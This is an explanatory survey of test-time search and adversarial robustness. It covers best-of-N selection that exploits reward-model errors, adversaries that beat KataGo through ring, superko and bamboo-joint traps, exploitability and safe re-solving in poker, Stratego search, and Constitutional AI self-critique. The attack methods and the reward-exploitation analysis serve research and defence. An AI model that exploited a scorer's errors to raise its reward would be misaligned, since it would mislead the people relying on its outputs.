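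Tian and colleagues therefore check whether a plan's actions fit its predicted outcome. They train a small second network to look at two consecutive predicted states and work out which actions would lead from one to the other. If the answer doesn't match the planned actions, the plan gets a penalty:

$$\text{new cost} = \text{predicted cost} + \lambda \times \text{mismatch}.$$

These world models predict one state for every five actions, and many five-action sequences lead to the same state. The second network therefore estimates only the sum of the five actions, which the two states determine on most of these tasks. The researchers call this a round-trip check because it goes from actions to predicted states and back.

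The check added at most 3.1% to the planning time. It raised the success rate after 30 iterations from 0.39 to 0.76 on Wall and from 0.64 to 0.79 on the cube task. With another planner and world model, success on Wall rose from 0.56 to 0.94. For planners that had rarely lost problems, the check produced no significant gain, and the success rate was sometimes lower with it (in one case, 0.52 instead of 0.67). So it makes sense to test whether a planner often loses problems before adding the check.

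The repair also doesn't make unlimited search safe. Raising the number of iterations from 30 to 60 lowered the success rate on Wall with the check from 76% to 65%, presumably because the planner had started to find wrong plans that passed the check. Replanning after the agent has executed part of the plan can work as well. On Wall, the standard protocol stops each search after 10 iterations and plans again from wherever the agent ended up. Under this protocol, the planner succeeded 88% of the time without the check and 89% with it.

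Selection also can't help if the options barely differ. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?*, studied a robot policy that proposes eight candidate actions and uses a learned value estimate to choose one. Choosing by this estimate was 1.66 percentage points worse than choosing at random, mostly because of one task. In 82% of situations, all eight candidates led to the same outcome. Even a selector that knew the outcomes in advance gained only about 1.4 points, which wasn't clearly distinguishable from zero.

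### Choosing the best of N answers

Language models use a simple version of this search, called best-of-$N$. The model writes $N$ answers to a question, a reward model scores each one, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer.

Suppose 30% of a model's answers are correct and the reward model scores nearly all answers sensibly, but one answer in a thousand is wrong and gets the highest possible score. With one sample, the system is right 30% of the time. With 10 samples it is right 96% of the time, because the samples almost always include a correct answer and rarely include a misleading one. With 100 samples this falls to 90%, and with 1,000 it falls to 37%. The reward model's average error is small in every case, but a larger search is much more likely to find a misleading answer.

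Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-$N$ can get worse in this way once $N$ passes a threshold. They also saw this in an experiment on school mathematics problems, where accuracy rose with $N$ and then fell, while the reward model's scores for the chosen answers kept rising.

Their theory also gives a limit that applies to any method of choosing among a model's answers. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's typical (root-mean-square) error on answers the language model normally writes. Let $C$ measure how rarely the language model writes the answers one would ideally want. If there is one ideal answer and the model writes it with probability $p$, then $C = 1/p$. The paper shows that, for any selection method, there are cases in which the expected loss compared with ideal answers is at least

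$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon.$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, this is 0.05. More computation can't remove this loss, because the reward model doesn't contain the missing information. A better reward model would reduce it, and so would a language model that writes good answers more often.

Within that limit, a search can still avoid getting worse. Huang and colleagues propose a method that favours higher-scoring answers but limits how much extra weight a high score can give to an answer the language model rarely writes. The reward model may be far off on such answers even when its average error is small. They prove that the method matches the best guarantee possible in their setting and that, if this limit on weight is set suitably, performance doesn't decline as $N$ grows. In the experiment on mathematics problems, the method's accuracy levelled off, while that of best-of-$N$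 declined. The guarantee depends on $\varepsilon$ being small, so it offers much less protection against an attacker who can corrupt the scorer.

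## Search combined with hardened networks

KataGo's search failed largely because the network misjudged rings throughout the tree. Adversarial training, which teaches a system to resist attacks by training it on them, could correct those misjudgements, and search might then catch the remaining mistakes. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested two versions of adversarial training and a program with a different type of network. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program, which made the attacks adaptive, meaning that the attacker could practise against the defence.

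### Three ways to measure robustness

Tseng and colleagues use three definitions of robustness. One of them, human robustness, requires that a system not fail where a person would succeed. The test involves a hypothetical observer who knows in advance where the system will go wrong and can hand those decisions to a human of ordinary skill who lacks that foresight. The system fails if the human would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. Every program in the study failed, since an amateur can defend against these attacks virtually every time. Against most of the ring attacks, capturing the adversary's stones inside the ring first is enough.

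Training-compute robustness is the least compute an attacker needs to train an adversary that wins a given share of its games while using no more compute per move than the victim. Experiments can only give an upper bound, because someone might find an attack that needs less compute.

Inference-compute robustness measures how well a system can use extra inference compute to correct its own mistakes. Let $w_a(n)$ be the victim's win rate against a fixed adversary $a$ when the victim uses $n$ visits per move. The faster $w_a(n)$ rises with $n$, the more robust the victim is against $a$. Robustness against a set of possible adversaries is the slowest rate of increase for any adversary in the set.

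To judge whether the victim's win rate rises slowly against an adversary, the researchers compare that rise with the rise against a copy of the victim that always uses 512 visits. The copy is one of the victim's possible opponents, so the slowest rise against any opponent can't be faster than the rise against the copy. If the victim's win rate against some adversary rises much more slowly than it does against the copy, the victim lacks inference-compute robustness.

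For example, going from 512 visits to 65,536 takes seven doublings. Even if each doubling added only 50 Elo points, a copy of the victim using 512 visits would win only about 12% of its games against the victim using 65,536. An adversary that wins 56% of its games against the victim at 65,536 visits is therefore much harder to overcome with more search than a superhuman opponent.

Tseng and colleagues call this definition more speculative than the other two. It also needs to be read alongside the win rates, because search cannot raise the win rate of a victim that already wins every game without it.

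The compute figures below include the training that each adversary inherited from earlier ones. They also use a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute than Wang and colleagues did, so the original cyclic adversary comes to about 10% of KataGo's total instead of 14%.

### Training KataGo on ring positions

Since December 2022, David Wu has started some of KataGo's self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack is already under way. The share was 0.08% at first and grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found new kinds of ring.

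According to *Early adversarial training*, a hardened network from May 2023, playing without search, beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games. But after further training, the adversary won 188 of 400 games (47%) against the same network with 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 (17.5%) with 100,000. The adversary still captured rings, but it built them around the middle of one side instead of in the corner. Its total training compute was 13% of the victim's.

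By December 2023, KataGo had received more than three times as much of this adversarial training. In the first of two attacks on that network, Tseng and colleagues trained the existing cyclic adversary further against a series of new KataGo networks as they came out. This "continuous adversary", again with 13% of the victim's compute, won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

The second attack started from an early checkpoint of the original adversary, before it had learned to capture rings, in the hope of finding a new strategy. The resulting "gift adversary" did find one. It used 6% of the victim's compute and won 91% of games at 512 visits, well above the roughly 64 visits at which the December 2023 network becomes superhuman. Its win rate fell sharply beyond 1,024 visits.

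The gift attack exploits superko, the rule against recreating an earlier board position. The adversary sets up a dead group in KataGo's territory, and KataGo needlessly plays a move that lets the adversary capture two stones. Superko then prevents KataGo from taking one stone back. The adversary uses the extra turn to complete a second eye, which brings the dead group to life. In one game described in *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo estimated its winning chances at 98% by move 24, gave away two stones at move 344, and lost the game after doing the same elsewhere at move 366.

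KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by superko, so it had the information it needed. Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions stay the same when the superko rule changes. His best guess is that the network has overgeneralised, because the same shape is usually harmless and superko almost never affects the right move.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. Against a network from May 2024, the gift adversary lost all 200 games at 512 visits, and the continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%.

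Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic adversary, which won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. They named it the "big adversary" because it makes KataGo form a larger, oblong ring. Training it took only 293 GPU-days beyond those already spent on the adversary from May 2023, for a total of 9% of the compute used to train the victim. During training it never faced a victim using more than 1,024 visits, and its win rate was still rising when the researchers stopped.

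The big adversary also won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the continuous adversary, which had trained specifically to beat that network. The network was therefore more exploitable than the 27% suggested, and the other win rates may also understate exploitability.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu used few adversarial games because he didn't want to weaken KataGo's ordinary play. Tseng and colleagues gave robustness a higher priority. They took the network that Wang and colleagues had attacked and trained it against the cyclic adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved network, and repeated this for nine rounds. When they trained the network, 18% of its games were against the latest adversary and the rest were self-play. The final network was about 107 Elo points weaker than the original at 4,096 visits, but still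 clearly superhuman.

In each round, the network quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary at 256 visits. It rarely reached 100%, even though these adversaries play terribly by ordinary standards.

The researchers tested the final network against three new adversaries:

- The final iterated adversary continued from the previous rounds and used 26% of the victim's compute. It won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, although it had never faced more than 512 visits in training.
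- The "atari adversary" started from the same early checkpoint as the gift adversary and used 5% of the victim's compute. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.
- The "stall adversary" started from the finished original adversary and used 9%. It won 91% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. Its name comes from its habit of passing for the first few moves.

All three still capture rings. The atari adversary gets the victim to include "bamboo joints" in its ring. A bamboo joint consists of two pairs of stones facing each other across a one-space gap. The opponent normally can't cut it, because if the opponent plays on one of the two points in the gap, the owner connects on the other. Near the end, the adversary threatens to cut a joint. The victim connects, which fills one of its own last liberties, and the adversary captures the whole ring. The victim could have saved itself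 by capturing one of the many loose stones the adversary had left in atari.

The adversaries used 600 visits per move against a 512-visit victim. Search helps them, but they don't need to search more than the victim to win. With the victim still at 512 visits, the gift, atari and stall adversaries won between 13% and 29% of games without any search, and between 55% and 91% with 64 visits.

### A different type of network

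Tseng and colleagues trained the vision-transformer program to test whether a different network design would remove the weakness without training on attacks. They trained it from scratch through self-play, using 563 GPU-days, and estimate that it is slightly superhuman with 65,536 visits. In a more parallel and somewhat weaker set-up, it won two of three games against professionals.

The original adversary won 2.5% of games against this program at 512 visits with no extra training. After 409 more GPU-days of training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The extra training alone took almost three quarters as much compute as training the program. Still, the attack needed little adjustment, which suggests that both types of network share the underlying error.

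The program's vulnerability to the original adversary also grew as it trained and became stronger, so ordinary self-play made the problem worse.

Lack of depth is probably not the main problem, because the program was still highly vulnerable on a 13×13 board, where rings should then have been much easier. A deeper transformer might still do better, since 16 layers may be too few to follow a ring around the whole board. Tseng and colleagues also built an 11×11 ring position that Black is winning. With 512 visits, the program gave White an average winning chance of 79.9%, which fell to 1.7% after they swapped one stone to break the ring. With 2,048 visits, the program gave White only 6.5% with the ring intact, so a moderate amount of extra search corrected this error.

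*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) mixes convolutional and transformer layers. Tseng and colleagues describe the resulting network as more robust than a similarly sized convolutional network on a set of ring positions, but still vulnerable.

### Which attacks survive more search

Converting the win rates to Elo makes it possible to compare how quickly each attack fades. The last column shows how many points the victim gained on the adversary, on average, each time its search budget doubled:

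| Victim | Adversary | Win rate at smaller budget | Win rate at larger budget | Victim's gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 47% at 4,096 | 17.5% at 100,000 | about 50 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Continuous | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 | about 70 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Big | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 | about 40 |
| After nine rounds | Final iterated | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 | about 30 |
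| After nine rounds | Atari | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 | about 270 |
| After nine rounds | Stall | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 | about 300 |

Doubling the search budget gains about 150 points in ordinary play, but more against the atari and stall adversaries and less against the other four. The table probably exaggerates this contrast, because the budgets differ and gains from search may shrink as budgets grow. But the contrast also appears at a single budget of 4,096 visits, where the network from the nine rounds lost 59% of its games to the final iterated adversary and 4% to the atari adversary.

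The hardened networks gained about 30 to 70 points per doubling of the search budget against the four attacks that lasted, compared with roughly 40 for the undefended KataGo against the original attack. Hardening lowered the adversaries' win rates at any given budget, but it didn't clearly increase the gain from each doubling against these attacks.

Hardening probably did increase the compute needed to find an attack that lasts. The atari adversary and the original cyclic adversary share an early checkpoint. After about 1,200 GPU-days, the original was winning nearly all its games against the undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits. The atari adversary had used 1,401 GPU-days when its win rate against the hardened network levelled off at 4%. The two training runs used different curricula, so some of the gap could have other causes.

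### Why some attacks fade and others don't

Tseng and colleagues have a convincing explanation for the gift attack. KataGo has to search enough to rate the gift highly, but not enough to reach the disaster that always follows within a few moves. If there are valuable moves elsewhere, KataGo will play those instead. Without them, its search will predict that the adversary accepts the gift and will explore the consequences. The adversary therefore has to balance the whole board more precisely as KataGo searches more.

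A ring attack has no such conflict. The less KataGo searches around the ring, the better the attack works, and the attacker can make the decisive mistake happen almost any number of moves before the capture.

Kellin Pelrine's attempts to copy the attacks by hand fit this account. He made the gift attack work against the December 2023 network without search, but failed several times at 256 and 512 visits. With the big adversary's method, he beat the same network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. The continuous adversary's method was much harder and took more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. In the game he won, the move that made the decisive threat against the ring also had another natural purpose, which may have drawn the search away from the threat. He also beat the vision-transformer program at 65,536 visits, and found this attack the easiest of the four.

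This doesn't explain why the atari and stall attacks fade, since they also target rings. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the attacks that keep working may have had more training, or that the outcome depends heavily on the starting checkpoint and curriculum. The second explanation fits poorly in some cases, because the big and stall adversaries both started from late checkpoints and used similar curricula, but only the big adversary works at high budgets.

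Total compute fits the results better. The continuous, big and final iterated adversaries each used more than 3,600 GPU-days, while the gift, atari and stall adversaries each used less than 2,500. This is only suggestive, because the comparison covers just six adversaries and involves several victims.

The atari adversary's 4% win rate doesn't establish that the hardened network, when using large searches, is safe from attacks trained with little compute. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it abruptly found a strategy that worked against large searches, and the atari adversary might have done the same with more training. The final iterated adversary shows that the hardened network still has weaknesses at 65,536 visits.

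### Routes to a more robust program

Defending against any one known attack turned out to be easy, but the defence doesn't carry over to variants that a human would see as almost identical. Wu points out that ring fights can differ in many ways, including the size of the ring, whether it has an eye, and how many liberties each group has. These differences combine into an enormous number of situations, and an adversary needs only one that the network still gets wrong.

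One remedy would be to train on many more attacks. In the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them, so Tseng and colleagues recommend looking for ways to generate attacks with less compute. One candidate is latent adversarial training, which alters a network's internal activations to provoke mistakes. The other remedy is to get the network to generalise better from each attack, but Tseng and colleagues don't know of an existing training method for Go that does this.

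As future work, Tseng and colleagues propose two other training methods that might avoid the shared blind spots of self-play. One is population training, such as PSRO, which trains a program against a growing collection of strategies that might include something like the cyclic attack. The other is DeepNash, which learned the board game Stratego by approximating an equilibrium.

They also suggest defences that update the victim while an attacker is still learning to exploit it, so that the attacker can't practise against a fixed target. This could work well for a program that people can reach only through a server. It would help much less with open-source software, because an attacker can practise on a private copy and then win the first public game.

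### KataGo since 2024

The release notes collected under KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) describe two relevant changes to the search in recent releases. One of them, from April 2025, makes the search by default properly examine both passing and playing on when a pass would end the game, provided it has enough visits. This addresses the type of mistake that the pass-adversary exploited.

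In October 2025, KataGo added an experimental option that helps the search remember tactics. If a user steps forward through a variation and KataGo finds a good move it had overlooked, it becomes far more likely to find that move after the user steps back. This could help with long refutations, but only if someone first steps forward along the right line. In a real game against a cyclic adversary, KataGo would often find the move too late to escape.

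KataGo has also adopted transformers. Its May 2026 release could train transformer networks but not play with them, and playable ones followed later that year. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, from a company that sells Go analysis, reports significantly stronger analysis with fewer misreads in complicated fights. That is good evidence of better ordinary play, but the vision-transformer experiment gives little reason to expect that the change alone will fix the weakness with circular groups. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an article adapted from a podcast interview, lists these groups among the things Go programs still struggle with.

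Nobody seems to have published a test of newly trained adversaries against these transformer networks. The study by Tseng and colleagues left out even the larger convolutional networks that KataGo began releasing in May 2024, because running them would have taken extra engineering work.

*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) proposes changing the search used in self-play so that it simulates a fallible opponent, much as A-MCTS does. On the opponent's turns in the tree, the search uses the normal PUCT rule for a limited number of visits, then freezes each move's share of those visits and samples all later replies in those proportions. The simulated opponent therefore keeps making mistakes that a longer search would correct.

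Joshi tested this in chess games where the program starts without its queen and has to rely on its opponent's errors. With ordinary MCTS, the program won 35% of games against a fixed opponent at 800 nodes per move but only 25% at 20,000, because the larger search assumed better replies than the opponent made. With search-contempt, it won 58% at 800 nodes and 82% at 20,000.

In self-play, the same method steers games towards positions that the network misjudges, which Joshi suggests could make programs less vulnerable to adversarial attacks. This is still speculative, because the evidence so far concerns playing strength and the variety of self-play games in chess. Since the method favours moves whose value changes between a small search and a larger one, it should find flaws like the gift more easily than the deepest ring traps, which look safe in both searches.

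## Search with guarantees in games with hidden information

Predictable poker players lose money however well they judge their cards, so some searches designed for poker come with a limit on how much an opponent can exploit them. No Go program's search has a useful limit of this kind. For the same reason, poker researchers often measure exploitability, the amount a best-responding opponent gains.

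A poker program usually starts from a blueprint, an approximate strategy for the whole game that its developers compute in advance. No-limit Texas hold'em for two players has about $10^{161}$ decision points, so the blueprint comes from a simplified version of the game that treats similar hands or bets as the same. During play, the program can solve the current subgame, everything that could follow from the present public situation, in more detail. Subgame solving is the counterpart of search in Go, but it can make the program more exploitable even if the program solves the subgame perfectly.

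### The Coin Toss game

Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, explain the problem with a small game. A coin lands heads or tails with equal probability, and only its owner sees the result. The owner can sell the coin or play on. If the owner plays, a second player guesses how the coin landed or forfeits. The guesser loses whatever the owner gains:

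| Coin | Owner sells | Owner plays, guess is heads | Owner plays, guess is tails | Owner plays, guesser forfeits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | +0.50 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Tails | −0.50 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

The guesser should guess heads 25% of the time and tails 75%. Playing is then worth 0.50 to the owner with heads and −0.50 with tails, the same as selling, so the owner averages 0. If the two selling prices were swapped, the guesser should guess heads 75% of the time, even though the guessing part of the game would be unchanged. The best way to guess therefore depends on a part of the game that the players never reach when the owner plays on.

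Suppose the blueprint has the owner play 3/4 of the time with heads and 1/2 of the time with tails. The guesser says heads half the time, says tails a quarter of the time and forfeits otherwise. The owner's best response is to sell with heads and play with tails, which earns 0.50 either way, so the blueprint's exploitability is 0.50.

Naive re-solving, which the literature calls unsafe, assumes that both players have followed the blueprint so far. Under that assumption, if the owner plays, the coin is heads with probability 0.375/(0.375 + 0.25) = 60%, so the best reply is always to guess heads. But an owner who expects this will sell for 0.50 when the coin is heads and play for 1 when it is tails, averaging 0.75. The extra computation has raised the exploitability from 0.50 to 0.75, although it solved the subgame correctly for an owner who follows the blueprint.

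Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, note that naive re-solving can be highly exploitable even if the blueprint is optimal. Against an optimal opponent, several replies are often equally good, so nothing makes the re-solver choose the mixture that protects it.

### Giving the opponent a way out

Safe re-solving drops the assumption about the owner's past choices. It solves a modified game in which the coin is equally likely to be heads or tails, and the owner chooses whether to enter the guessing stage or take a fixed payment. The payment is what the owner could earn by playing on against the blueprint, which is 0 with heads and 0.50 with tails.

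The guesser can limit the owner to these amounts by following the blueprint, but can't make the owner earn less, because the owner can always take the payment. In every solution, entering is therefore worth at most 0 with heads and at most 0.50 with tails. Neither kind of owner gains from the change of strategy, so the exploitability can't rise. Always guessing heads is no longer a solution, because an owner with tails would enter and earn 1.

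The modified game still has many solutions, including the blueprint and any strategy that never forfeits and guesses heads between 50% and 75% of the time. One refinement, Maxmargin, maximizes the smallest improvement over the blueprint. Another, Reach, takes account of what the owner gave up earlier. An owner who plays with heads has passed up a sale worth 0.50, so the guesser can safely let the owner earn somewhat more from playing with heads than under the blueprint.

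| Method | Chance of guessing heads | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 50% (forfeits 25%) | 0.50 |
| Naive re-solving | 100% | 0.75 |
| Safe re-solving | 50–75%, or the blueprint | 0.25–0.50 |
| Maxmargin | 62.5% | 0.375 |
| Reach with Maxmargin | 50% | 0.25 |
| Optimal play | 25% | 0 |

The safe methods guarantee only that the re-solved strategy is no worse than the blueprint, so it may still have any serious weakness the blueprint has.

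### Measured exploitability in poker

Brown and Sandholm measured these methods in reduced versions of Texas hold'em that were small enough to compute a best response. The blueprints sorted hands into groups, or buckets, and played every hand in a bucket the same way. The table gives exploitability in thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand, for the larger of their two "flop" games and for a "turn" game:

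| Method | Flop, 200 buckets | Flop, 2,000 | Flop, 30,000 | Turn, 200 | Turn, 2,000 | Turn, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 | 684.6 | 465.1 | 345.5 |
| Naive re-solving | 65.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 | 130.4 | 86.0 | 79.3 |
| Safe re-solving | 179.6 | 101.7 | 23.1 | 454.9 | 321.5 | 251.8 |
| Reach with Maxmargin | 134.0 | 72.2 | 18.8 | 424.4 | 298.3 | 233.5 |
| Reach with estimated payments | 49.3 | 38.5 | 9.8 | 116.8 | 85.8 | 72.6 |

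Naive re-solving did better than the guaranteed methods in all three settings of a smaller flop game and in five of these six settings. In the sixth, it made the best of the large flop blueprints almost ten times as exploitable. So the naive method is usually the better choice, but nothing limits how badly it can fail, and a developer who can't compute exploitability won't know when it has failed.

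The method in the last row gives up the strict guarantee. It sets the opponent's payoff to an estimate of what they would earn if both sides played optimally, instead of what they could earn against the blueprint. Even a poor blueprint can produce a good estimate of this value. For the basic version of this idea, Brown and Sandholm prove that exploitability is at most $2\Delta$ above the lowest level achievable by changing only the subgames, where $\Delta$ is the largest error in the estimates. If the estimates are bad, the result can be worse than the blueprint.

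Re-solving also helps when an opponent makes a bet that the blueprint doesn't include, as an adversary might do deliberately. The older approach treated such a bet as a similar one in the blueprint. In a test with one bet size missing from the blueprint, that approach had an exploitability of 1,465, while solving a new subgame after each unexpected bet reduced it to between 119 and 150. Brown and Sandholm used the technique in Libratus, which beat four top professionals by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 120,000 hands.

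### Learned values in ReBeL

The guarantees above assume the program can solve the subgame to the end. In a longer game it has to stop early and use a value network's estimate, as KataGo does, but hidden information changes what the network has to evaluate.

*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) uses a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the stakes double whenever either player chooses scissors. Optimal play is 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors. Against an optimal opponent, every choice has an expected value of 0, so a search that looks one move ahead and compares these values can't recover the right mixture. The value of a choice depends on how often the player makes it.

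The program ReBeL evaluates public belief states, which consist of everything both players have seen plus the probability that each player holds each possible private hand. In a game where each player has one of 52 cards, that means 104 probabilities. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that a network given only the public history is evaluating a position with no well-defined value.

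ReBeL solves each subgame to a limited depth with counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which repeatedly shifts both players' strategies towards actions that would have done better so far. The average strategy over many iterations approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by switching strategy. During self-play, the network trains on the solved values.

In a real game, ReBeL has no access to the opponent's strategy, so it can't compute the true probabilities. It picks one CFR iteration at random and assumes that both players follow that iteration's strategies. The resulting plan may be predictable by itself, such as playing rock every time in the modified rock-paper-scissors. That plan is safe as long as ReBeL arrives at it only 40% of the time and the opponent can't tell when.

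Brown and colleagues prove a bound on how far this is from optimal. If the value network is wrong by at most $\delta$ at every belief state where the search stops, and each subgame gets $T$ iterations, neither player can gain more than about

$$\delta C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\sqrt{T}}$$

by switching strategy, where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants that depend on the game. (The paper prints an additional factor of $\delta$ in the second term. This is probably a mistake, since a perfect network would then guarantee perfect play after any number of iterations.)

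Only the second term shrinks with more search. If both constants were 1 and $\delta$ were 0.1, the bound would be 0.2 after 100 iterations and 0.11 after 10,000, and it would never fall below 0.1. More search during training can reduce $\delta$. A second theorem bounds the network's error by a constant divided by $\sqrt{T}$, but it assumes an idealised network that stores the latest value for every belief state it has seen.

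The ReBeL paper reports the program's exploitability in small games. In four versions of Liar's Dice, a bluffing game with hidden dice, it was at most 0.015 to 0.024, depending on the version, compared with 0.001 to 0.002 for CFR on the whole game. In a poker endgame, ReBeL was about as exploitable as CFR after 125 iterations on the whole game. Top poker programs typically use 100 to 1,000 iterations.

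In full no-limit hold'em, ReBeL could only be tested by playing matches. It beat the professional Dong Kim by 165 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard deviation of 69. It also won heavily against local best response, a program that uses a limited search to look for weaknesses. These results are some evidence of robustness, but a stronger attacker might have found weaknesses that these opponents missed.

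### Student of Games

*Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) combines a growing search tree, as in MCTS, with CFR and safe re-solving. From one decision to the next, the program carries forward the probabilities of its own possible hands and the values its opponent could obtain with each of theirs. Those values constrain the new search, just as the owner's payments constrain the guesser in Coin Toss. Student of Games gets its guarantee from safe re-solving, whereas ReBeL's guarantee requires the same search algorithm in play as in training.

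Schmid and colleagues prove that the program approaches perfect play as the available computation and the network's capacity to represent the right values both increase, so search alone is again not enough. They report low exploitability in small games where they could compute it. In large games, their evidence is the program's playing strength. It plays chess and Go well, and it beat the strongest openly available program at no-limit hold'em and the best previous one at Scotland Yard, a board game about catching a hidden fugitive.

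### Why the guarantee doesn't cover a blind spot

In ReBeL's bound, $\delta$ is the largest error at any belief state where the search might stop, not the average error. A network can be almost perfect on the positions that occur often in self-play and still have a very large $\delta$ because of one type of position that rarely occurs there.

The theorem also covers games without hidden information, where ReBeL becomes similar to AlphaZero. Suppose such a program played Go with a network like KataGo's, which often estimates a 99% chance of winning when KataGo is about to lose a ring. Then $\delta$ would be close to the largest possible error, and the bound would permit almost any loss. The cyclic attack therefore doesn't contradict guarantees of this kind.

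Developers also cannot simply measure $\delta$ in a large game, because they would need the true value of every relevant belief state. Testing on self-play data gives only the average error over familiar situations. The training data also matter a great deal. When Brown and colleagues trained a value network on random belief states instead of self-play, it learned nothing useful for the poker endgame.

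ReBeL reduces one source of unfamiliar situations, since it forms its beliefs the same way in play as in training. But the opponent still chooses public actions, so an adversary could look for a rare sequence of bets that leads to a badly misjudged belief state, much as the cyclic adversary leads KataGo towards a ring.

### Superhuman Stratego

Stratego is much harder for these methods than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and with over $10^{33}$ possible arrangements, a program can't list a probability for each one. Texas hold'em has only 1,326 possible private hands.

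Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, avoid this with a second network that samples likely arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, their program Ataraxos plays out 1,000 continuations of up to 40 moves across these samples and averages the resulting value estimates $\hat q$. It then picks its move at random from the distribution $\pi$ that maximises

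$$\sum_a \pi(a)\hat q(a) - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,p),$$

where $p$ is the network's own policy and $\rho$ is a simple random policy. The two penalties keep the result close to $p$ and stop it from becoming too predictable. The visit counts in MCTS make a similar compromise between values and priors, but there the network's pull fades as the search grows, whereas Ataraxos keeps it fixed.

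Ataraxos has an Elo rating of 2,095 without search and 2,218 with it. The search penalises departures from the network's policy, and when the researchers removed that penalty, the rating fell to 1,733, lower than without search. They explain that the search had overfitted to quirks of its own network, which simulates both players, and that its plans failed against anyone who played differently.

Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player ever, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Sokota and colleagues report no exploitability figure, and they didn't train an adversary against the program. Niemeijer had some chance to act as one, since he knew that Ataraxos wouldn't adapt to him and had three weeks to prepare between games. He also earned an extra $100 for each win. This is a better test than a few casual games, but 20 games are very few compared with the million or so that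 the cyclic adversary trained on.

The search also resembles naive re-solving in that it samples hidden pieces as if the opponent had played like Ataraxos so far. According to Kubicek and colleagues, restricting the search to a single small update limits how much exploitability can increase, but it can still increase in the worst case.

### Longer searches with a fixed anchor

Kubicek and colleagues tested whether a program could safely retrain its policy for longer during play. In one version, it keeps paying a penalty for departing from a fixed reference strategy. They prove that if the reference has exploitability $\varepsilon$, the penalty has weight $\eta$, and the largest payoff is $R$, then solving the whole game this way gives an exploitability of at most

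$$\varepsilon + R\sqrt{\frac{4\varepsilon}{\eta}}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $R = 1$ and $\eta = 1$, the bound is 0.21. With $\eta = 0.02$ it is about 1.4, which is more than a player can lose in a fair game with these payoffs, so it guarantees nothing. Applying the method separately to each subgame can also lead to losses above the bound.

They computed exploitability in three small games, with a weak, a medium and a strong blueprint for each. Every method they tried, including the one from Ataraxos, improved the highly exploitable blueprints, and a learned version of safe re-solving improved them the most. But in two of the games, the learned version made the strongest blueprint slightly more exploitable. The researchers suspect that the search had too little time to converge and that its value estimates and samples were too noisy. The theorem for safe re-solving assumes an exact solution,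 which a learned search doesn't provide.

In larger games they couldn't compute exploitability, so they played the search against blueprints from separate training runs. The search won over 80% of Battleship games, and the theoretically unsafe version often scored higher than the safe one. As in Brown and Sandholm's poker results, the method with the weaker guarantee can do better in ordinary play. These matches don't test how well an opponent trained against the search could do.

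## Self-reflection and tree search in language-model agents

The game programs described so far search with the exact rules of their game. A language model that reviews its own draft usually has no such rules, and neither does an agent (a program in which a language model takes actions, such as clicking on web pages) that looks ahead before it acts. Often, another call to the same model has to judge the draft or action.

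### Critique and revision in Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used self-critique to train an assistant at the AI company Anthropic. They started with a model trained only to be helpful, which often complied with harmful requests, and put it through these steps for each request:

1. The model writes an answer.
2. An instruction based on a written principle asks the model how its answer is harmful, and the model writes a critique.
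3. A second instruction asks the model to rewrite the answer without the harmful content.
4. The model repeats the critique and the rewriting until it has made four revisions, each time with a principle drawn at random from a list of 16.

In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The draft recommends an app, the critique is that this invades the neighbour's privacy, and the revision advises against it.

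The researchers collected revisions for about 183,000 requests and trained a new model on them, along with ordinary helpful answers. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of answers using similar principles, and its choices guided further training. Here, critique produces better examples for the network to imitate, as search does in AlphaZero's training. The finished assistant doesn't critique its drafts when it talks to users, so the results don't show how well critique would work as a defence at inference time.

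The first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content, and later revisions helped less. But the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models did almost as well when they revised without one. This suggests that much of the benefit came from reminding the model to be harmless, rather than from finding a fault in the draft.

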